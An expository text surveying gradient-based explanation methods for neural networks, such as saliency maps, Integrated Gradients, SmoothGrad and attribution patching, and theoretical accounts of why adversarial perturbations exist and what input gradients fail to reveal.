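The first numerical evidence for saliency maps came from the localisation task of the ILSVRC-2013 ImageNet challenge, in which entrants had to draw a box around the object. Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network on class labels alone. They took the colours of the most salient 5% of pixels as a sample of the object and the colours of the least salient 30% as a sample of the background. A standard segmentation program then used these colours to separate object from background, and they drew the box around the largest connected region labelled as object. They repeated this for the five classes the network rated most likely.

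Their entry got 46.4% of the test images wrong, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on bounding boxes. Their entry from the year before, which also used supervised training for the task, had an error of 50.0%. Some of the errors in the newer entry were not caused by the maps, because a correct answer also requires the right class, which was missing from the network's five guesses on 17.7% of validation images.

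So the most sensitive pixels lay on the object often enough to be useful. It is harder to tell how much the maps contributed, because the colour segmentation could spread from a few well-placed pixels to the whole object. The researchers did not report how well the same procedure would work with, for example, pixels from the centre of the photograph, where people tend to place their subject. Later researchers tested more directly what such maps show.

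### The least change for the greatest effect

Simonyan and colleagues connect the map to the object by saying that large derivatives mark the pixels that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most", and that one can expect these pixels to correspond to the object's location.

The first sentence follows from the definition of a derivative, but it could equally describe an adversarial perturbation. Under an l2 limit, the most effective small change points along the gradient, so a saliency map shows that perturbation with the signs removed and the three colour channels merged. Under an l1 limit, the most effective small change alters only one colour value of the map's brightest pixel.

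The second sentence is an empirical claim, since a network could be at its steepest in the background.

Even where the claim holds, it is compatible with adversarial examples. A network might be most sensitive on an ostrich's neck and still change its answer because of a faint pattern there that no person would notice. The pattern works because of which pixel values it raises and which it lowers, and the map discards that information. So the map can show where a network is sensitive without showing whether the network responds to anything a person would call a neck.

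Satkiewicz and colleagues kept the sign of each derivative and moved photographs ten steps along the logit gradient of ResNet50, a standard image classifier. The changes were mostly noisy and looked like adversarial perturbations. They then softened the backward pass so that inactive ReLUs no longer blocked the signal completely. Steps along the softened direction for "ostrich" added necks, eyes and beaks to photographs that contained no ostrich. This suggests that the weights of an ordinary network hold recognisable patterns. But the softened direction is not the network's derivative, so it does not measure how sensitive the network is to those patterns.

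### From sensitivity to contribution

One early repair was to multiply each derivative by the value of its input:

gradient times input = x_i × ∂S/∂x_i.

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the gradient multiplied by the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The product is meant to measure how much an input contributes to the output, rather than how sensitive the output is to that input. The paper also shows that layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's score backwards in shares from layer to layer, gives the same product when all activation functions are piecewise linear and the shares take the bias terms into account.

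*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out two side effects of multiplying the gradient by the input. If black has the value 0, a black pixel always scores zero, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. A sharp edge in the photograph can also produce an edge in the map where the gradient has none, so some of the crispness of these maps may come from the photograph.

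Nor does multiplying by the input help where the derivative is zero. The earlier example of a function that rises and then goes flat can be written as

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x),

with the flat part starting at x = 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised f by 1. Researchers call this *saturation*. Shrikumar and colleagues met a practical case with a network that detects DNA sequences containing two particular patterns. On a sequence with both, gradient times input missed one of them.

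Their own method, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. *Integrated Gradients*, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced in 2017, keeps ordinary derivatives but collects them along the whole way from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average derivative along that line, and the factor in front is the total change in the input value. For the function above, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives 1, the full rise in f.

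In practice a program adds up derivatives at a limited number of points. Five evenly spaced points give 0.8 in this example, and 25 give 0.96. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5%. Gradient times input is the crudest version, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, because it uses a baseline of zero and a single point, the input itself.

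The exact attributions always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness, so a user can check whether they have used enough points. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. But it fixes only the total. Any other path from the baseline to the input gives the same total but may divide it differently among the inputs.

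Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs rise from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the first input with the whole increase of 1, because the first input is always the smaller along the straight line between these points. Switching the inputs to their final values one at a time and averaging over both orders instead gives each input a credit of ½. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proves that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but acknowledges that the choice between these two answers is somewhat subjective.

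The attributions also depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, the black ball again receives no attribution, because x_i − x′_i is zero for every black pixel. The usual advice is to pick a baseline with a score near zero, but an adversarial perturbation can also push an image's score for a class to zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* warns that attributions computed from such a baseline could include artefacts of the perturbation, so it recommends an image without any signal, such as a black one.

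Researchers are still revising integrated gradients. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, list variants that blur the image progressively, avoid steep stretches of the path or average over many baselines. Integration reduces but does not remove the problem that an imperceptible change to the input can drastically alter the attribution map while the prediction stays the same. Myana, Jha and Wu address this by changing how the derivatives at each point divide up the change in output.

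### Averaging over noisy copies

Raw saliency maps look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over the picture. Smilkov and colleagues suggested that those pixels may really be central to the network's decision, or that the derivative may fluctuate so quickly that its value at one point means little. To examine the second possibility, they gradually added a small amount of fixed random noise to a photograph and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel. The derivatives changed considerably, even though the images looked identical and the network classified all of them correctly.

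SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad_i(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∂S(x + ε_k)/∂x_i,

where each ε_k is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and more than 50 copies made little further difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged this by eye, since they had no correct map for comparison.

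With enough noisy copies, SmoothGrad is the ordinary gradient of a smoothed model, S_σ(x), defined as the average of S(x + ε) over all possible noise ε. A small change to x moves every noisy copy by the same amount, so the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*.

This equality holds only if the derivatives are averaged with their signs. Sarpong and Commey show that a common version, which takes absolute values first, breaks it. For example, suppose a function zigzags finely between 0 and 0.01, with alternating slopes of +1 and −1. Noise that spans many of the zigzags averages them out, so the smoothed function is almost flat and the signed average is close to 0. The average of the absolute slopes is 1 everywhere. This can't be the gradient of the smoothed function, because a function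 with slope 1 everywhere would rise without limit, while the smoothed function stays between 0 and 0.01. Taking the absolute value after averaging does less harm, since it discards only the sign of the smoothed gradient.

A smoothed map therefore describes a different function from the one the classifier applies to the photograph. The recommended noise is 15 to 30 times as large as the average distortion that Szegedy and colleagues needed to fool AlexNet. If the bright specks in a raw map are real sensitivities that an attacker could exploit, SmoothGrad may average them away. It does not remove all of them from the map, because smoothing a linear function leaves its gradient unchanged, and linear classifiers also have adversarial examples.

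Smoothing does make the gradient more stable. Wang and colleagues prove that if the model's output never exceeds F in size, the smoothed gradients at two inputs differ by at most 2F/σ² times the distance between the inputs, so doubling the noise cuts this limit to a quarter. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) expands the smoothed gradient into the original gradient plus terms with higher derivatives and powers of σ. Those terms are the difference between the gradients of the original and smoothed models, so the expansion does not contradict the limit, although it appears in a section headed "SmoothGrad Does Not Make Gradient Smooth". The expansion also assumes a function with several derivatives, which a ReLU network lacks at its kinks.

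SmoothGrad does not fix saturation either. For f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, it gives practically 0 when σ = 0.2, because almost no noisy copies fall below 1. When σ = 1, it gives 0.16, which is the share of noisy copies that fall below 1.

### Derivatives inside the network

One can also stop the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. *Grad-CAM* (2016) differentiates a class's logit with respect to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each of which shows where in the picture one learned pattern occurs. It weights each map by its average derivative, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. It then enlarges the result into a coarse picture of the regions that favour the class.

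For text, derivatives have to be taken with respect to something inside the model, because a word can't be increased slightly. Language models first turn each token, a word or a piece of one, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and those numbers have derivatives. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* applied Integrated Gradients to the embeddings in a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The baseline was an embedding of all zeros, which corresponds to no actual text. As expected, the model used "how many" as a sign of a numerical answer, but it also used the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a translation model, the method attributed the German "morgen" mostly to "morning", though the calculation took 100 to 1,000 points because the network was so nonlinear.

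Researchers who want to know which parts of a language model produce a behaviour often use *activation patching*. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a name. They then rerun the first prompt with one component's activation replaced by its value from the second, and measure how the output changes. This change is the component's contribution relative to the second prompt.

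This takes a separate run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a,

where a and a′ are the component's activations on the first and second prompts and L is the chosen measure of the output. This is the first-order approximation from perturbations of images, applied to a change inside the model. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, describe it as a standard step in searches for circuits, the groups of components behind a behaviour.

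Unlike a saliency map, the estimate approximates a definite quantity, which anyone can measure by carrying out the patch. Kramár and colleagues recommend doing this for the highest-ranked components to remove false positives. This check skips important components whose estimates are wrongly near zero, so the researchers also looked for such misses and found two main causes.

One problem is again saturation. Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, uses a softmax to turn scores into weights. When only one score varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends. For example, if a score of 7 gives a token a weight of 0.999 and the patch lowers the score to −3, the weight falls to 0.047. The slope at 7 is about 0.0009, so the estimated change is −0.009, while the true change is −0.95. Recomputing the softmax exactly and using derivatives only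 for the rest of the network fixes this, and takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation, since a component's direct effect on the output can nearly cancel its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9.5, the total is 0.5. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 5% reduces the estimated total to 0.025, a twentieth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates, which requires an extra backward pass per layer.

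Zhang and Wang looked for a more general account of the error. The largest part of the error is usually ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. This curvature comes mainly from the network after the component. The curvature from that later part of the network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the component itself and almost uncorrelated with it. A correction that used only the local curvature made the estimates worse. Zhang and Wang argue that earlier fixes were incomplete because those fixes were local. This criticism applies more to the softmax fix than to the cancellation fix, which deals with later layers.

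They propose dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the original estimate. A ratio near or above 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate, and for components with such a ratio, they add the curvature term as a correction. If the output in the attention example were simply the weight, the ratio would be about 5, correctly marking the estimate as unreliable. But the correction would only change the estimate from −0.009 to −0.055, still far from −0.95, because the curve is nearly flat at the starting point and bends only later.

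Zhang and Wang therefore also split large changes into steps and recompute both derivatives at each one, much as Integrated Gradients does. In the example, five steps give an estimate of −0.99. On Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the five-step version reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82%. Integrated Gradients would have needed about 25 days on one graphics processor for each task. These estimates still cover one component at a time. Patching several together adds an interaction for every pair, and the work of measuring those interactions grows with the square of the number of components.

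## Mathematical accounts of why small changes matter so much

Some of a network's sensitivity to its input could have causes other than learning, although gradient-based explanation methods assume that it reflects what the network learned. An image has thousands of values, so the tiny effects of changing each one can add up. Networks also start training with random weights, and parts of these may remain after training. If an untrained network is about as easy to fool as a trained one, a steep gradient is weak evidence of learning.

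### The linear argument

Goodfellow and colleagues began with the simplest case, a score w·x, where x is the image and w a list of n weights. Suppose that each pixel value may change by at most ε. A perturbation r changes the score by w·r, and each term of this sum is largest when the pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The best perturbation is therefore r = ε sign(w), and it raises the score by

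w·r = ε(|w₁| + … + |w_n|) = εmn,

where m is the average magnitude of a weight. The largest change to any one pixel value stays at ε however many values there are, while the effect on the score grows with n.

An AlexNet-sized input has 150,528 values. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and each value changes by 0.007 in the direction that raises the score, each change adds only 0.00007, but together they add about 10.5. If the score is the difference between two logits, the ratio of the two probabilities changes by a factor of more than 30,000. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the small shifts cancel, and the total is typically about 0.00007 × √150,528, or 0.03, which changes the ratio by about 3%. The two perturbations have the same l2 and l-infinity norms, but the one aligned with the weights has about 388 times the effect.

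A network isn't linear, but its loss has a first-order approximation at every image, so the same reasoning gives

r = ε sign(∇loss).

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the *fast gradient sign method*. It needs one backward pass, whereas the 2013 search recomputed the gradient many times for each picture. A step of 0.007 changed how GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph. On GoogLeNet's scale for pixel values, this is about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record.

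The tests on handwritten digits used a much larger step of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, which leaves the digits readable. The method is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, and it raised such a classifier's error rate on threes and sevens from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout network, whose neurons output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

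Training on random noise barely helped, as the calculation with random signs would suggest. Maxout networks trained on digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the examples made with the gradient.

A single step could also succeed on a curved function, so its success does not prove that the network is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues had two further pieces of evidence. When they moved a digit along the perturbation's direction, the logits followed nearly straight lines with a few bends. And when a maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The rate was 54.3% for the maxout network and a network whose units respond only near particular points. Goodfellow and colleagues took this to suggest that networks resemble the linear classifier for the same data, which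 would help to explain transfer, though they acknowledged that it does not account for every shared mistake.

### Why linearity is not enough

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) object that the formula εmn leaves out the size of the original score, which also grows with the number of pixels. Suppose that every weight has magnitude m, and let a be the average pixel value after multiplying each pixel by the sign of its weight. The score is then mna. The best perturbation shifts it by mnε, so m and n cancel, and the answer changes only if ε is larger than a. In the example above, an image with a = 0.1 has a score of about 150, so a shift of 10.5 does not change the answer.

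To test this, they enlarged the images of threes and sevens from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The l2 length of the perturbation needed to fool them on 99% of digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the change per pixel stayed at about 0.16, so having fifty times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool.

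They also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. In each image of 100 × 100 pixels, the left half was random noise and the right half was all black or all white, depending on the class. The trained classifier ignored the left half and gave every pixel in the right half equal weight. Changing its answer meant shifting the right half past mid-grey towards the opposite colour, which also changes the true class.

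Linearity therefore explains how small changes add up, but not why the weights allow a small total to change the answer. Tanay and Griffin argue that this happens because the decision boundary can tilt until it lies close to the data. Suppose that the two classes lie near u = 1 and u = −1 along one direction, and that the images hardly vary along a second direction z, where typical values are around 0.001. The score u separates the classes, and so does u + 100z, because the second term typically changes the score by only about 0.1. An image at u = 1, z = 0 is a distance of 1 from the boundary under the first score, but under the second, lowering z by slightly more than 0.01 changes the answer.

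Such a tilt barely changes accuracy on ordinary images. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the variance along z is a millionth of the variance along the other direction. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the answers, but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical image. They attribute strong tilting in linear classifiers to overfitting, and report that a proper level of regularisation prevents it. This fits the 2013 measurements, in which stronger weight decay made linear classifiers harder to fool.

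They also noticed that the perturbations for linear digit classifiers look like an average three with an average seven subtracted from it. The gradients behind them show something the classifiers learned about digits. The perturbations for GoogLeNet look like fine noise, so an explanation that works for the digit classifiers may not work for a deep network.

### Image size and the scale of the first weights

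Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, started from the general form of the linear argument. For any differentiable network, the largest first-order increase in the loss under an l-infinity limit of ε is

ε ‖∇loss‖₁,

that is, ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. For a grey image, this sum is the total brightness of a saliency map made from the loss gradient.

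The formula ignores curvature, so they checked it on networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several methods. For every method, the average l1 norm of the gradient predicted almost exactly how often small attacks succeeded.

They then asked how this norm depends on the number of inputs, d. Suppose a neuron adds up d inputs of size about 1, using random weights of size s. The terms partly cancel, so the total is about s√d. Training programs therefore start with weights of about 1/√d, which keeps the total near 1. If a perturbation changes each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the changes don't cancel, and the total shifts by ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d. With 150,528 inputs and an ε of 0.007, the shift is about 2.7, compared with a typical total of 1. Goodfellow and colleagues had held the weights at a fixed size, which made the effect grow with d instead of √d.

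Smaller weights would not solve the problem, because they shrink the score along with the shift. Tanay and Griffin's cancellation does not apply either. It requires the score to grow as fast as the shift, which happens only when the weights line up with the image, and random weights do not line up with any image.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √d growth for many fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks before training. To test whether it persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to as many as 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a network with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but vulnerability and the l1 norm of the gradient both still grew in proportion to √d.

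Nothing in the data made this growth necessary, because copying pixels adds no information. A network could average the copies and apply the function it would have learned on the small image. Each pixel's derivative would then shrink as the number of copies rose, and the l1 norm of the gradient would stay the same. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier did roughly this with enlarged digits. The results of the two experiments probably differ because that classifier's solution does not depend on its starting weights, whereas a network may retain part of its random starting weights after training. Strong enough adversarial training removed the dependence on image size in the CIFAR-10 networks.

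Training also added sensitivity. After the loss on test images reached its minimum, further training improved accuracy a little but made the gradients considerably larger. The gradients shrank on the training images while growing on the test images, and the gap was wider for larger images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training points, networks may revert to the gradient properties they had at initialization.

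### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights and no training has learned nothing about any image. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that most such networks nevertheless have adversarial examples close to most inputs. Their networks have a single output, whose sign is the answer, and each layer is much narrower than the one before. The distance to a change of answer is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

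‖x‖₂ / √d.

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) shows why small changes matter so much in a network with one hidden layer and random weights. Suppose the input has d values and length √d, so the values are about 1 in size on average. The output is the sum of many positive and negative terms that mostly cancel, leaving a number of size about 1. The gradient also has length about 1, and it hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. A step of some fixed length along the gradient therefore takes the output past zero, however large d is.

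Daniely and Mehalel (2026) give an easily checked version of the last part of this argument in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. Suppose the output has absolute value at most a, the gradient at the input has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient's length is then at least 2C/3 throughout that region. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output's sign changes. The difficult part of the proof is showing that random networks meet these three conditions.

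Researchers have extended the result from narrow networks to most standard designs. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) covers deep ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers other activation functions. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) added convolutional networks, the type most used for images in this research. Their proof gives a distance to adversarial examples of the same order as for fully connected networks and shows that a single gradient step can find them, whereas an earlier proof for convolutional networks gave a longer distance and no method for finding the examples. The 2026 proof requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and layers that do not widen too much.

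The quantity ‖x‖₂/√d is the root-mean-square pixel value, so it cannot exceed 1 for an image with values between 0 and 1. The theorems do not specify the constant that multiplies it, so they can be compared only roughly with trained networks. The perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found for a small digit network and for AlexNet had an average length of at most a few times ‖x‖₂/√d. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to separate odd from even digits, on images scaled so that ‖x‖₂/√d was 1. For most digits, they found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units.

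So a steep gradient and a small input change that alters the answer do not show that a network has learned a feature. The theorems hold for any fixed input, so in a random network they apply equally to a photograph of an ostrich and to meaningless noise. Daniely and Schacham also emphasise that the vulnerability comes from the network, not the data, since it occurs even on tasks that another classifier could solve robustly.

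Training changes a network's weights, so the theorems do not establish that a trained network is vulnerable for the same reason. Some trained networks are also not close to linear at this scale. Bubeck and colleagues point to networks trained to resist a single gradient step, which still fail when an attacker takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. If those networks were linear over that distance, the smaller steps would work no better than the single step.

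### Directions that training leaves alone

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, show that training leaves part of the random initial weights unchanged. Suppose one pixel is black (value 0) in every training image. The derivative of the loss with respect to any first-layer weight on that pixel has the pixel's value as a factor, so it is always zero, and the weight keeps its random initial value throughout training. The trained network is therefore sensitive to that pixel, even though it learned nothing from it.

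The same happens for any combination of pixels that never varies. Each training image changes a first-layer neuron's weights by a multiple of itself, so the total change is a weighted sum of training images. If all the images lie in a linear subspace, so does this sum, and the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its initial value. The perpendicular directions are the clearest case of *off-data directions*, along which the training data hardly vary.

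Melamed and colleagues prove that the off-data part of the gradient is large. They consider a network with one hidden layer of m neurons and train only the first-layer weights, from a standard random start. If k neurons are active at an input and ℓ of the d dimensions are off-data, the length of this part is very likely to lie between

√(kℓ / 2md) and √(2kℓ / md).

With half the neurons active and 90% of the directions off-data, that is between about 0.47 and 0.95. The input itself has a length of about √d, which is 28 for a digit image scaled to values around 1.

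A large gradient alone doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because the gradient could change along the step before the output changes sign. A second theorem covers this case, provided there are also many more off-data directions than neurons. It shows that a single off-data direction can change the network's answer at any point in the data subspace, with only the sign and length of the step depending on the input. Such a perturbation moves the image away from all real images at once, including those of other classes.

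Real images only approximately fit this description. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions contain 95% of the variance, and in MNIST, 153 of 784 do. The images still vary slightly in the remaining directions, so training can change the weights there, but only a little. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries could therefore arise without overfitting, because the boundary is tilted when training starts and training on these images does little to straighten it.

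The account also predicts that smaller starting weights and weight decay should both help. With smaller random weights at the start, less of them remains after training. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, including those that the data never affect. If each step removes 0.01%, less than 1% of an unaffected weight remains after 50,000 steps. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on three-layer networks, using digits projected onto 32 dimensions. The distance to the nearest input that changed the network's answer increased for off-data perturbations and for unrestricted ones, but hardly changed for perturbations within the data subspace. The leftover weights therefore cannot be the only source of sensitivity.

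### Changing the map without changing the decisions

If the data do not determine the gradient in off-data directions, someone can also set it deliberately. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, use the example of a bank that decides on loans with the score

0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income,

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income is on a similar scale. The derivatives, 0.9 and 0.1, expose the discrimination. Now suppose that everyone pays 40% of their income in tax. The bank adds taxes as a third input, and adds to the score the term

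1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes).

This term is zero for every applicant, so it changes no decisions. But the derivatives are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes, which makes gender look irrelevant.

The new gradient correctly measures sensitivity, because an applicant who reported taxes that did not match their income could get a completely different decision. But it does not describe how the bank decides on real applicants, whose taxes always match their income.

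Anders and colleagues prove a general version for data on a curved surface. For any classifier and any target map, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs on the data but has a gradient close to the target. If the data have d dimensions, the input space has D, and all derivatives are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared difference between the gradient and the target is at most d/D. If CIFAR-10 images really had only 216 dimensions, this bound would be about 0.07.

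The proof shows that such a classifier exists but does not construct one for a real network, so Anders and colleagues trained image classifiers to keep their outputs close to those of the original network while producing explanation maps that showed the number 42. On three standard image collections, the maps for test images closely resembled the target, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single altered network produced the false picture for the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients still satisfies completeness in such a network, so checking that its attributions add up correctly would not reveal the manipulation.

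Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that points along the data. In the loan example, this means removing the component in the direction (0, 0.4, −1), because real applicants don't differ in that direction. Both versions of the bank's score then give about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), and gender dominates again. For images, this method requires first estimating the directions in which the data vary near each picture. They used the nearest training images for simple datasets, but for CIFAR-10 they needed a separate network, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

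The projected maps of the original and altered networks looked alike, and training a network specifically to manipulate its projected maps was much less successful. The projected maps were also less noisy than ordinary gradient maps, which suggests that some of the noise in ordinary maps comes from directions that lead away from the data. This is also one proposed explanation for why adversarially trained networks have clearer gradients.

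### When training itself prefers a fragile solution

A trained network can be fragile even without leftover weights. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies data that form k clusters in d dimensions. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another, and all points in a cluster share a label, +1 or −1. The clusters are far apart, so a robust classifier is possible.

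Frei and colleagues construct a network with one neuron for each cluster. Each neuron is active near its own cluster and inactive near the others, so the network is sensitive to changes in only one cluster's direction at a time. For 100 exactly perpendicular clusters in 10,000 dimensions, with centres of length 100, the output at a centre has size 2 and the gradient has length 0.04. Reducing the output to zero therefore takes a perturbation of length 50.

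A linear classifier can label the same centres correctly if its weight vector is the sum of all the centres, each multiplied by its label, divided by d. Its score at each centre has size 1, but its gradient has length √(k/d) = 0.1, so a perturbation of length 10 is now enough to bring the score to zero. The perturbation moves the example slightly away from its own cluster and slightly towards or away from each of the others, and these 100 small effects on the score add up.

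The main theorem is that training a network with one hidden layer leads to the second kind of sensitivity, even though the network could represent the first solution. The proof uses a known property of training with very small steps: once the network classifies every training example correctly, its weights approach a solution that separates the examples widely relative to the size of the weights. Frei and colleagues show that every solution that training can approach in this way is accurate on new examples, but that a perturbation with a length of order √(d/k) changes almost all of its answers, provided that each label has a substantial share of the clusters. Adding neurons does not prevent this. The direction of the perturbation depends only on the data, so the same perturbation works on all networks trained in this way.

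These perturbations consist of the cluster centres, the patterns that determine the label. The sensitivity therefore reflects label information that the network learned, although the perturbations are too small to move an example into another cluster. In the networks that Melamed and colleagues studied, the off-data sensitivity reflects only the random initialization. Both kinds of sensitivity produce a steep gradient and a nearby change of answer, so we cannot distinguish them by either observation.

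The two theorems describe different stages of training. Frei and colleagues consider the limit of endless training, where the weights grow without bound and each neuron's weights point along a weighted sum of training examples. The random part left from initialization keeps its original size, so its share of the weights shrinks towards zero. Real training ends much earlier. Melamed and colleagues note that the derivative of the loss shrinks exponentially as the output grows, so the weights almost stop changing once the network classifies every example correctly by a comfortable margin. A network whose training stops at that point can have both kinds of sensitivity.

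## Proofs of what an input gradient leaves undetermined

A program can compute a network's input gradient exactly, so any doubt is about what we can conclude from it. In the loan example, the bank rewrote its score so that the gradient hid its discrimination, but its decision on every real applicant stayed the same. Gaps like this between gradient and decision can also arise without dishonesty. Some appear even in the best possible classifier for a task, and another can occur without changing any probability for any possible input. Proofs establish how large these gaps can be, but each relies on assumptions that a trained network may not satisfy.

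### A large derivative for an uninformative input

In the earlier suppressor example, a = y + n is the label y (1 or −1) plus a random disturbance n, and b = n is the disturbance alone. The perfect classifier is a − b, and its gradient is (1, −1). The derivative for b can even be larger in magnitude than the derivative for a. If an instrument records the disturbance in units ten times as large, so that b = n/10, the perfect classifier becomes a − 10b and its gradient is (1, −10).

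*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* works out a more general case, in which the disturbances in the two inputs are normally distributed and only partly correlated. If s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations and c is their correlation, the weights of the best possible classifier satisfy

w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂.

The suppressor's weight is therefore zero only if the disturbances are uncorrelated. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01, so the classifier is slightly more sensitive to the suppressor than to the input that contains the label. Better training cannot remove this sensitivity, because any classifier without it makes more mistakes.

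Measuring contribution instead of sensitivity does not help either, because two standard tests of importance also give the suppressor b a positive score. The first drops b from a − b, so the output becomes y + n and the average squared error rises from zero to the variance of n. The second shuffles the values of b among the examples. The output becomes y + n − n′, where n′ is the disturbance from another example, and the average squared error is twice the variance of n.

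In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed a different measure for linear models, the *pattern*, which is the covariance of each input with the model's output. The classifier a − b outputs y, so with equally common labels its pattern is 1 for a and 0 for the suppressor b, even though it uses b. A cruder classifier that uses a alone outputs y + n, and its pattern is positive for b because b also contains the disturbance n. The pattern describes how inputs and outputs vary together in the data, so it cannot replace the gradient as a description of the function.

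The best reply to the suppressor argument is that the perfect classifier does depend on b. If the instrument reads 1.5 too high, the output for an example with label 1 falls from 1 to −0.5, and the answer is wrong. The gradient predicts this drop exactly, but the pattern does not indicate it.

The gradient misleads a reader who takes it as evidence about the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that a person who changes a suppressor to improve the real outcome may change only the model's prediction.

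A gradient also cannot distinguish a suppressor from a misleading cue, such as a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one class. Both can produce bright pixels away from the object in a saliency map, but a network that relies on the watermark may fail on pictures without it, whereas using a suppressor can make a network more accurate. Telling them apart requires the data as well as the network, because the watermark is statistically related to the label and the suppressor is not. Bright pixels in the background are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the wrong thing, since it might be using the background to correct for the lighting on the object.

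### Adding the same function to every logit

In the suppressor example, the gradient correctly describes how the output depends on the inputs. However, a logit gradient can misdescribe how the network's answer depends on them.

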